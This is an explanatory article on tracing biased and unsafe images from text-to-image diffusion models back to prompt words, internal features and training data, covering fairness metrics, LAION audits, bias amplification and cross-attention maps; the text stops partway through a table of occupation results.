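# Tracing harmful and biased images from diffusion models to prompt words, internal features and training data

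## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image, and what it means to trace a harm

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, if closely related flow-matching models are counted as diffusion models, as most people count them. Developers train these models on millions or billions of captioned pictures. The trained models sometimes produce pictures that are sexual, violent or hateful, or that show the same kind of person whenever the prompt doesn't specify one. People can look for the source of such a picture in the words of the prompt, the numbers inside the network while it ran, or the pictures it learned from. The way the model makes an image determines what can count as an answer in each place.

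### Making an image out of noise

Training starts by spoiling good pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later models adapt. They define a schedule of 1,000 noise levels, and one formula gives the noisy version of a picture at any level t:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is a grid of random numbers from a normal distribution, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. On their schedule, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 at level 500, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At level 1,000 the picture's weight is about 0.006, and none of it is visible.

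The network receives the noisy picture, the level t and, in text-to-image models, a representation c of the caption. It must guess the noise that went in. Writing ε̂ for the guess, the training loss is the squared error, averaged over pictures, levels and draws of noise:

Loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

This loss has no term for people, occupations or safety. Any regularity that helps the network guess the noise will lower it. If most pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, then a guess that leans towards a woman's face is the better guess for a very noisy picture with that caption.

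Generation reverses this process. A procedure called the sampler starts with a grid of pure noise, uses the network to guess the noise in it, removes part of the guessed noise, and repeats the operation on the result. Rearranging the first formula gives an estimate of the finished picture at every step, (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ. Early estimates are blurry because many pictures are compatible with the noise, and the guess with the smallest squared error lies near their average. The sampler therefore removes only a little noise at a time. Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps; later samplers need from a few to about fifty. The network uses the same weights at every step and takes the step number as an extra input, so a single picture is the product of perhaps fifty runs of one network, each working on the result of the last. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) observed in *Prompt-to-Prompt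 Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that the early steps already settle the picture's layout.

The original sampler adds a little fresh noise after each step. Deterministic samplers don't, so the prompt, the weights, the sampler's settings and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates the starting noise) fully determine the image. An investigator can therefore rerun the same generation with one thing changed.

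Most current models do all this on a compressed version of the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate network to shrink pictures to a small grid of numbers and expand them again. They then trained the diffusion model on the grids. If the shrinking factor is 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. This saves computation, because most of the information in a digital picture concerns detail that nobody sees. For tracing, it means that each location inside the network corresponds to a block of pixels in the image.

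### How the prompt steers the image

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, and added start, end and padding symbols) and turns each into a vector. The denoising network takes in these vectors at every step. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoiser. Many newer systems instead use an encoder that has already been trained and don't train it further. This makes the source of a harm harder to trace, because some of what the system associates with "nurse" may come from the encoder's training data, which the people who built the image model may never have seen.

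On its own, the caption steers the picture rather weakly. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they deleted the condition at random, in 10 or 20 percent of cases for the best results, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. During generation they ran the network twice at each step and exaggerated the difference:

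guided guess = ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t)]

With w = 0 the model follows what it learned about pictures with this caption. As w grows, the sampler pushes each step further towards whatever distinguishes pictures with the caption from pictures in general. (Many programs quote 1 + w as the "guidance scale".)

Guidance also makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans tested their method on small pictures of labelled objects, using two common scores. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at w = 4. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. It improved slightly with a little guidance, but worsened from 1.8 without guidance to 26 at w = 4. They warned that lost diversity could do harm where some parts of the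 data are already underrepresented.

A toy calculation shows how guidance can make a model's output more skewed than its training data, without any further fault in the data. In its idealised form, guidance multiplies the learned probability of a picture by the w-th power of the probability of the caption given the picture. Suppose a model has learned that four in five pictures of nurses show women, that women and men are equally common in pictures overall, and that nothing else about the pictures matters. The odds of 4 to 1 that a picture of a nurse shows a woman then become 16 to 1 at w = 1, or 94 percent women, and 64 to 1 at w = 2. Real guided sampling does not follow the idealised formula exactly, as Ho and Salimans point out, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but does not predict its size.

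The denoising network comes in two main designs. The older U-Net passes the picture through coarser and coarser grids and then back up to full size. It takes in the prompt through cross-attention layers, in which each place in the image gives a weight to each token. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer, the design behind language models, could replace the U-Net without loss of quality. Early text-to-image transformers kept cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), instead joined text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, and according to *TIDE* (2026) most leading models now do the same. This matters for tracing because information then flows between text and image in both directions at every layer, as *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) explains. A U-Net's cross-attention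 layers all use the same text vectors, but in the joint design the vector that began as "nurse" picks up information from the half-made picture as it moves through the layers, so deep in the network it no longer represents the word alone.

### Measuring what went wrong

Tracing a harm requires first deciding what to count. For unsafe content, researchers usually use a second model to classify the images. The unsafe rate is the share of images that a specified safety classifier flags among those generated from a specified set of prompts. The contamination rate is the corresponding share of training images.

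The measured rate of unsafe images depends on the classifier as much as on the model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures from one model. LlavaGuard flagged 16.6 percent and ShieldGemma 19.3 percent, while LlamaGuard and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker each flagged 9.2 percent. On the 7.94 million training pictures the range was wider, from 1.21 percent for LlavaGuard to 12.76 percent for LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard therefore flagged by far the largest share of the training data but tied for the smallest share of the output, so no fixed factor converts one classifier's figures into another's. The classifiers were more consistent when used to compare models. When Friedrich and colleagues trained full-size models on increasingly contaminated data, all four classifiers rated the model with the cleanest data as the least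 unsafe.

The choice of prompts affects the unsafe rate even more. The same model produced images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe for 1.2 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts and for 18.3 percent of 9,000 prompts meant to provoke such images. An overall unsafe rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the test. It also has no legal meaning, because the classifier's makers drew up the list of unsafe categories (violence, nudity, self-harm and so on).

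The random starting noise, which is set by the seed, also affects whether an image is unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues generated 16 images for each of 256 of their test prompts, changing only the seed. For 57 percent of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 2 percent every image was, and for 40 percent it depended on the seed. When a prompt in that last group produces an unsafe image, the starting noise is part of the reason.

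Bias needs a different measure because it usually appears only across many images. A single picture of a woman in a nurse's uniform is unobjectionable, but a hypothetical model that returned a woman in 95 of 100 images for the prompt "a photo of a nurse" would be biased. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) included "nurse" among its four test occupations for Stable Diffusion as one that earlier work had found to lean female.

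Their measure, the fairness discrepancy, is the straight-line distance between the shares the model produces and a reference set of shares. If the model produces 80 percent men and 20 percent women and the reference is an even split, each share is off by 0.3, so the discrepancy is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The nurse example scores 0.64, and a model that showed only women would score 0.71, the maximum for two classes. With four classes and an even reference, the maximum is 0.87, so equal scores for gender and race do not mean equal skew. Across the four occupations, unmodified Stable Diffusion averaged 0.564 for gender, roughly what a 90 to 10 split would give.

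Shi and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels, so an uncertain classifier makes a model look fairer than it is. For example, if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 90 percent for each image, a true 80 to 20 split appears as 74 to 26, and the score drops from 0.42 to 0.34.

The reference shares are a normative choice that no measurement can settle. Shi and colleagues use an even split, though their formula accepts any target. Suppose nine in ten working nurses in some country are women. The 95 percent model then scores 0.07 against the workforce, which seems nearly faultless, but 0.64 against an even split. People who want pictures to mirror the workforce will judge this output fair, while people who don't want pictures to reinforce its imbalance will judge it biased. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that a generated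 person has no actual gender or ethnicity, so the classifier or human rater goes by hair, skin and clothes. Saying that a model "yields women" therefore means that it yields pictures a classifier labels as women.

### Three questions about one picture

With a deterministic sampler and fixed settings, the whole process fits in two lines:

picture = generate(prompt, seed, weights)

weights = train(training pictures and captions, training settings)

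To find which words led to a picture, we vary the prompt and keep the weights and seed fixed. To find which internal features contributed to it, we keep the prompt fixed too and change the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce, partway through a run. To find which training pictures taught the model to produce it, we change the training data, obtain different weights, and generate again with the same prompt and seed.

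To trace the nurse example to the prompt's words, an investigator would generate a few hundred pictures from "a photo of a nurse" and, with the same seeds, a few hundred from "a photo of a person". If the share of women falls from 95 percent to 50, the word "nurse" caused the difference. The investigator might also check whether the association is only in the vector for "nurse" or has spread to the symbols that the encoder adds around it.

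A researcher looking inside the network would search for a pattern of activations that accompanies women's faces under this prompt, perhaps using a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits activations into more recognisable parts. To test the pattern, the researcher would suppress it while the model runs and check whether men appear, whether they still look like nurses or lose the uniform too, and at which of the fifty steps the suppression has to happen.

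Tracing a harm to training data means finding the images whose absence from training would have weakened the model's tendency to depict nurses as women. Photographs of women with "nurse" in the caption are the obvious candidates, but pictures of hospitals, of other caring occupations, or of men captioned "doctor" could also have contributed.

All three inquiries can succeed at once. The word "nurse" may have led to the images of women, a certain group of features may have carried the association, and some tens of thousands of photographs may have taught it. These findings are compatible because each describes what happens when one thing varies and the rest stays fixed. For the same reason, they can't be treated as shares of responsibility. If removing the word, suppressing the features and deleting the photographs would each bring the model back to an even split, then each accounts for the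 whole skew, and the total is 300 percent. Showing that the prompt caused the skew therefore doesn't clear the training data. The three inquiries also leave out some causes. They all hold guidance strength constant, but it can turn a mild tendency into a near certainty, as the toy calculation showed.

### Correlational and counterfactual answers

Any of these questions can have a correlational or a counterfactual answer. A correlational answer identifies something that was present or active when the model generated the image. For example, the network gave the token "nurse" a high weight around the face, a certain feature fired, or a certain training photograph looks much like the output. A counterfactual answer identifies something without which the image, or the share of women across many images, would have been different. Claims about causes and remedies need counterfactual answers, but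 correlational answers are far easier to get, often from a single run.

A feature can be highly active while a model generates an image and still be the wrong one to adjust to correct a bias. Shi and colleagues found this in a model that generates faces without a prompt, about 30 percent of them men. They tried to balance the output by adjusting a small number of internal features. When they chose the most active features, the fairness discrepancy rose from 0.226 to 0.303, meaning the imbalance got worse. When they chose features by their estimated effect on a gender classifier's output, the discrepancy fell to 0.002.

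A counterfactual such as "without the word 'nurse'" must also specify what replaces the word, since "person", "doctor" and a blank may each give a different result. Changing a word can also alter more of the image than intended. When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" and kept the seed, they got a cake of an entirely different shape, so comparing one image with its altered version may reveal little about the word's effect. Comparing the share of images that show a trait over many seeds addresses this, but it suits a tendency like the nurse example better than it suits a single offensive image.

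Redundancy is a subtler problem. If two features can each produce a woman's face on their own, suppressing either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The same problem arises with training photographs that have near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. A change in the output is therefore good evidence that the removed feature or photograph mattered, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that it didn't.

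Computing time limits which counterfactuals researchers can observe. Swapping a word takes seconds, and suppressing a feature takes little longer once somebody has found it, but removing a training picture means training the model again. Friedrich and colleagues spent about 2,600 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on 21 training runs, or roughly 120 hours a run, and most of those runs were for a model of modest size. At that rate, a single processor would need more than 100,000 years to leave out each of their 7.94 million pictures in turn. Researchers who want an answer for individual pictures therefore estimate the effect from the model's gradients, using influence functions and related methods. Those who want to observe the effect directly remove or add thousands of pictures at a time.

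## Audits that compare outputs with training data

Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals or retrain it can still count what appears in its outputs and, if its training data are public, compare those counts with counts from the data. Most of this work concerns LAION-400M and LAION-5B, two collections of captioned web images that the nonprofit LAION released in 2021 and 2022. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, but outsiders know little about the training data for DALL-E or Imagen.

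### What the training data contain

LAION took its images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used each image's alt text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the image, as the caption. It kept only the pairs that scored high enough on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They typed ordinary words into the dataset's search page, and several, including "Aunty", "Nigerian" and "Latina", returned pornographic images. The search page ran on CLIP, which could have introduced the association between these words and pornography, so they also searched the text of all 413,871,335 entries. "Desi", a word for South Asian people and things, appeared in 34,516 captions. In 34.1 percent of these entries, the caption or web address also contained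 one of seven terms such as "porn", "sex" and "hot". The share was 28.2 percent for "Latina" and 16.4 percent for "Nun".

These shares are rough because "hot" is often harmless and there is no rate for captions in general to compare them with. If the program matched parts of words, it would also have counted "photo". LAION's own safety label rated 79 percent of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label was unreliable, though the crude word list may explain some of the disagreement.

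In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with its successor, LAION-5B, which is several times larger. They ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier flagged 0.298 percent of the first sample and 0.344 percent of the second, a rate that would come to about 8 million of the 2.32 billion captions in the English part. The confidence intervals are narrow and don't overlap, so the rate did rise by this classifier's standard. It is less clear whether the larger size caused the rise, because LAION had also relaxed its CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, as Birhane and colleagues point out. They also found that LAION's image filter did little to remove hateful text, since 0.24 percent of the images it passed as safe had captions that the classifier rated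 as probably hateful.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Their presence doesn't establish how much they contributed to what the models can produce. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and on 30 August 2024 released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion pairs, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material (LAION, 2024). Builders of newer datasets have adopted the cleaned release and filter further. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset that includes LAION images only if they are also in the cleaned version. Its makers ran three more classifiers over their whole pool and removed another 1.19 million images, leaving 118.6 million.

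The two audits by Birhane's teams counted words, while *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in the images. LAION distributes links rather than images, so auditors have to work with the images still online. The same is true of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines. Girrbach and colleagues recovered 90.7 percent of LAION-400M. Their software found 199.9 million people who appeared large enough to label, and classified about 42 percent as men and 35 percent as women.

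Among images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the whole dataset. People labelled Black were 51 percent more common, and people labelled White were 22 percent less common. Matching caption words doesn't distinguish suspects from victims or police officers, so these figures measure how often a group appears in connection with crime, which is probably also what a model learns. The ethnic labels are uncertain too, because two human annotators agreed with each other barely more often than they agreed with the classifier.

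### What the models produce

An audit of outputs needs only the ability to generate images, so it can cover far more models. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such audits, used 3,217 prompts meant to be gender-neutral, covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt had five phrasings ("a person", "someone", "a colleague" and so on), and each of five models generated 40 images per phrasing, or 200 per prompt. The models were two versions of FLUX.1 and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5.

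The full set contained 3,217,000 images. One program located the people in each image, and a vision-language model classified their apparent gender. When tested on 229 photographs labelled by humans, the vision-language model made one mistake. The researchers dropped images with no recognisable man or woman and images that showed both, which left 2,293,295. For each model, they also dropped any prompt with fewer than 100 usable images.

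The models show men more often than women by default, and the exceptions are mainly activities stereotypically associated with women. Averaged over the five models, women made up 88 percent of the images for baby care, 85 percent for crafts and 83 percent for shopping, but only 9 percent for computer games, 8 percent for car maintenance and 3 percent for mowing. Housework also divides by stereotype, with women in 68 percent of the laundry images. Across activities related to making money, women appeared in 24 percent of the images.

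Places lean further towards men. Even school settings, the group with the highest share of women, reached only 68 percent, while places connected with cars had 7 percent and industrial workplaces 9 percent. Musical instruments show how the default and the stereotype combine. The flute and the violin, which people tend to associate with women, had higher shares of women than the other instruments, but instruments as a group still came out at 27 percent. (A few prompts weren't neutral after all: activities that mentioned a son produced almost only men.)

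Occupations gave the most extreme results, with images showing 96 percent women for nursing jobs and about 1 percent for construction. Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with US workforce statistics for 365 occupations. The main FLUX.1 model exaggerated the gender majority in 86 percent of the occupations held mostly by men and 61 percent of those held mostly by women. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did so in 82 percent and 41 percent respectively, so it showed too few women in most occupations where they are the majority.

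Newer models haven't clearly improved. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 77.0 percent of the images from version 1.5, 77.3 percent from 2.1, 81.0 percent from SDXL and 70.1 percent from 3 Medium. Women hold 48 percent of scientific jobs in the United States but made up only 1 to 18 percent of the generated scientists, depending on the model. The comparison between generations is less certain than the overall skew toward men, because Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width SDXL was designed for, and checked their gender classifier by hand on only 50 images.

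In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) tested five models with prompts in several languages and found that standard bias metrics agreed only partly with human ratings. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 51,300 images from 27 systems, including closed ones such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro. People outside the companies that built those two systems cannot compare their output with their training data.

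Comparing outputs with the share of women in the workforce is a poor substitute for comparing them with the training data. A model can show too few women scientists because it exaggerates patterns in its training data, or because it accurately reproduces web images of scientists, which mostly show men. Gupta and Brown call any difference from the workforce figures "amplification", which covers both cases. Trends across models are just as hard to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues found rising rates of unsafe output across 17 released models, but those models differ in many ways besides their training data.

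### The bias amplification paradox

A model that learns to imitate its data ought to reproduce the data's gender balance, so it is odd that studies kept finding models more skewed than their training sets. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for the reason in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. For each of 62 occupations they sampled 500 training captions that mention it, and measured the percentage of women in the accompanying pictures, T. They then generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and measured the percentage of women in those, G. The amplification for one occupation and one prompt is

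A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Bias amplification is positive when the generated images are further from an even gender split than the training images are. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the output, then averaged the amplification over the rest. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points.

Training captions and test prompts are different kinds of text, which complicates the comparison. The prompts deliberately omit gender, but 59.5 percent of the captions stated it explicitly. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, among pictures of mechanics, 68 percent of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30 percent of those for men.

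Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of which show women, and that 136 of the women's captions (68 percent) and 240 of the men's (30 percent) state the gender. Of the 624 captions that don't, only 64, about 10 percent, belong to pictures of women. A model that had learned the data perfectly would then produce about 10 percent women for the prompt "a photo of a mechanic", which doesn't state a gender either. The model would seem to amplify the bias by about 10 points if its images were compared with all 1,000 pictures, because the share of women would be 40 points below an even split instead of 30. This amplification disappears when the comparison is limited to the 624 pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

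Seshadri and colleagues report that women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones. But women's share of the training pictures was 40 percent where the caption stated a gender and 10 percent where it didn't.

Captions and prompts can also mean different things by the same word. The training captions with "president" included presidents of companies, clubs and sports associations, while the model drew heads of state, often American ones. To correct for this, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The average gap, in percentage points, shrank with each kind of matching:

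| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest in meaning and not stating a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

They then removed the mismatch altogether by using the original training captions as prompts, and the gap for version 1.4 fell to 0.68 points. This figure slightly understates the gap, because many of the captions state a gender, which the model followed 98 percent of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, the gap was 2.05 points.

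Roughly two thirds of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing unlike texts. How much remains depends heavily on the prompt. With "A photo of the face of", the gap fell from 10.24 points to 1.11, which is not significantly different from zero. With "A portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 to 8.72, leaving about half of the original gap unexplained. Possible causes include guidance, which can strengthen a learned tendency, and the CLIP text encoder, whose effect Seshadri and colleagues couldn't isolate because its training data aren't public.

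Matching changes what one would try to fix, though the output is no fairer and nine in ten of the engineers are still men. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would bring the dataset closer to balance but might do little for the prompt "engineer", because the model could associate them with the longer phrase instead. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the unmatched comparison, illustrating amplification with the fall in women's share of engineers from 25 to 10 percent.

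### Predicting a model's bias from its data

The labels for LAION-400M let Girrbach and colleagues extend the comparison from 62 occupations to more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the captions that contain it, kept the pictures that show only women or only men, and computed the share showing women. They computed the same share for images that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". Those models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so the older LAION-400M served as a stand-in for their training data.

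The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A linear fit explained 64 percent of the variance between words in version 1.1 and 63 percent in version 1.4. Words that accompany pictures of women in the data therefore tend to produce women in the output, and this held across a far wider vocabulary than anyone had tested before. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

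Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that 60 to 70 percent of the bias can be predicted from the data. This figure is easy to misread. It describes how closely the points follow a line, whatever the line's slope. If a model turned every 60 percent majority into 70 percent and every 70 percent majority into 90 percent, the fit would be perfect even though the model doubled every imbalance. The remaining third also doesn't measure what the model adds by itself. Some of it may reflect associations that pass through related words, and some may come from the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found, since this comparison used every caption containing the word.

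Even an exact match between the training data and the outputs doesn't show what caused a bias. If women appear in 95 percent of the training pictures captioned "nurse" and in 95 percent of the generated pictures of nurses, the association may still come from other pictures or from the text encoder. The counts also don't identify which photographs influenced a particular image. To tell these sources apart, researchers would have to change one of them, for instance by retraining the model on data in which only the pictures captioned "nurse" are different.

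## Reading cross-attention maps

Audits compare large collections of images, so they reveal little about any single picture. For one picture, the easiest evidence to get about the prompt is the weights that a U-Net's cross-attention layers already compute while generating it. The weights for one token, laid out as a grid, form its cross-attention map. Anyone who can run the model can save these maps. They often look like explanations because the map for "hat", for example, is usually brightest over the hat. Researchers have used them to measure bias and to locate nudity, but how much the maps explain depends on what the weights do inside the network.

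### Queries, keys and values

A cross-attention layer computes a query vector for each place in the half-made picture. From the text encoder's output it computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The key determines which places the token matches, and the value is what the token passes on to them. With the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values as the rows of K and V, the layer computes

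weights = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

output = weights · V

where d is the number of entries in a key. The product Q · Kᵀ gives every pair of place and token a score, which is high when the query and the key point the same way. The softmax turns each place's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Suppose the prompt is "a nurse smiling", and one place on the face has scores of 0 for "a", 2 for "nurse" and 1 for "smiling". (This leaves out the start, end and padding tokens.) The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The layer mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the network's features at that place. Because the weights sum to 1, "smiling" can lose weight at a place just because "nurse" matches it better.

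Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads that each compute their own queries, keys and values. The first version of Stable Diffusion has 128 cross-attention heads in all, so a run of fifty steps produces 6,400 grids for every token. The grids range in size from 64 by 64 places down to 8 by 8.

### Adding thousands of grids into one map

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed the standard way to combine cross-attention maps in *What the DAAM*. Diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM) takes a token's map from every layer, head and denoising step, enlarges each to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and adds them up. To get a mask with a definite edge, it keeps the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction, usually 0.4, of the summed map's highest value.

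Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives had practical problems. Gradient methods would have needed a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel at every step. Making small changes to the input would have given counterfactual evidence, but in their pilot experiments these changes produced very different images.

The DAAM paper tests how well the maps outline objects. The researchers generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and another 100 after randomly swapping the captions' nouns. They then outlined the objects by hand and compared the outlines with the maps. The score is intersection over union, the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover, given here in percent.

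On the ordinary captions, DAAM scored 64.8 for 80 common kinds of object and 60.7 for all countable nouns. A mask of the whole image would have scored about 21. Mask2Former, a program trained on human outlines of the 80 kinds, scored 84.0 on those but only 32.5 on all countable nouns. CLIPSeg, which also learned from human outlines but accepts any word, scored higher than DAAM on both, with 78.6 and 71.6. DAAM scored only a few points lower on the captions with swapped nouns, so the maps also work for scenes the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

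Many words have no outline to compare a map with, so Tang and colleagues also asked people how well the highlighted area reflected the word. They started with 2,800 pairs of words and prompts, covering 14 parts of speech, and three of the 50 raters judged each pair. They dropped every pair that any of its raters found too abstract, which left six parts of speech, so the results cover only the easier words. On a five-point scale, maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives were rated about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". The researchers also conceded that several different maps could seem to fit the same word. A map for "quickly" might fit "running" just as well, so the ratings show only that the maps are plausible.

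Some inferences from the maps held up when Tang and colleagues changed the prompt. The maps for adjectives tended to extend well beyond the objects the adjectives described. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the scene, and the shed didn't look clean. When they kept the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden too.

DAAM weights all attention heads equally, although heads differ in what they respond to. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged only the heads most relevant to a chosen concept. They found these heads with an earlier procedure that counts, as the model generates random images, how often each of 34 concepts (such as animals or electronics) gets a head's highest average attention weight. For animals, they used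 the top 30 of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

On 100 images of ten kinds of animal, the 30 selected heads scored 77.7 and DAAM scored 75.4, measured against masks from an automatic segmentation program. The 30 least relevant heads scored 61.7, so heads clearly differ, but the gain over DAAM is small and depends on how many heads are selected. At the same threshold, 20 heads scored 70.0 and 40 scored 74.1, both worse than using all the heads. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same animal benchmark.

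Selecting heads may be more useful for ambiguous words. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The DAAM map for "mouse" covered both, but the animal heads highlighted only the rodent and the electronics heads only the computer mouse. The overall average therefore hid the fact that the two meanings had reached the image through partly different heads. This is only one example, but the same could happen with a prompt word that has both a harmless and an offensive meaning.

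### Asking about a word that isn't in the prompt

The prompt "a photo of a nurse" contains no word for gender, so DAAM has no gender map to offer. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, removed this limit by adding a second prompt, the attribution prompt, which plays no part in making the picture. They save the queries from the original run, compute keys K′ from the attribution prompt, and calculate

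map weights = softmax(Q · K′ᵀ / √d)

They then enlarge the grids and add them up, as in DAAM. If the model drew a monkey from the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the attribution prompt "mouth" produces a map that highlights the monkey's mouth. If the attribution prompt is identical to the original prompt, the result is the DAAM map.

An open-vocabulary map looks like a map for a word in the prompt, but the word it maps, such as "mouth", wasn't in the prompt. It shows where the network's state would match the word if someone had supplied it. Since "mouth" passed no value vector to the network, it can't have caused anything in the picture. The map can help an investigator find a trait that nobody asked for, but it doesn't show which word, if any, caused the trait.

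The choice of word matters a great deal. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20 kinds of object, using 600 images from simple prompts and 1,100 from COCO captions. With ordinary class names, their maps scored 70.4 on the simple prompts and 58.2 on the COCO captions, while DAAM scored 66.2 and 48.4. The whole advantage came from cleaning up the masks afterwards, because without that step they scored the same as DAAM.

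They got a larger improvement by adjusting the token itself. For each class, they took one image with a hand-drawn mask and used gradient descent to change the token's vector until its map fitted the mask, which took less than a minute. The scores rose to 82.5 and 69.2. The change was greatest for "person", from 19.7 with the ordinary word to 60.9 with the adjusted token. The ordinary word's poor map is a problem because most research on bias is about people.

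### Overlap between gender and occupation

Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, used open-vocabulary maps to look for biases that a count of outputs might miss. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". The attribution prompt repeated this text and added the demographic attribute, gender or race. For the attribute and for the occupation, they kept the 30 percent of pixels with the highest totals. The overlap between the two masks is again intersection over union, this time on a scale from 0 to 1:

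overlap = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

They interpret a high overlap as entanglement, meaning the model has tied the attribute to the occupation. The average overlap was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race. These figures need a baseline. Two unrelated masks that each cover 30 percent of an image would share 9 percent of it by chance and together cover 51 percent, which gives an overlap of about 0.18. Real maps of unrelated words probably overlap more, because the maps for many words highlight the main subject. With DAAM's threshold, Tang and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.475 for unrelated pairs of words, although their masks weren't limited to 30 percent of the image.

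Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the skew of the outputs, as the difference between the shares of men and women according to a classifier. Zero is an even split and 1 means that only one gender appears. Six of the 20 occupations show how loosely the two measures are related:

| Occupation | Overlap with gender | Gender skew in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 0.487 | 0.32 |
| Journalist | 0.434 | 0.02 |
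| Nurse | 0.404 | 1.00 |
| Waiter | 0.370 | 1.00 |
| Driver | 0.214 | 0.68 |
| Mechanic | 0.175 | 0.88 |

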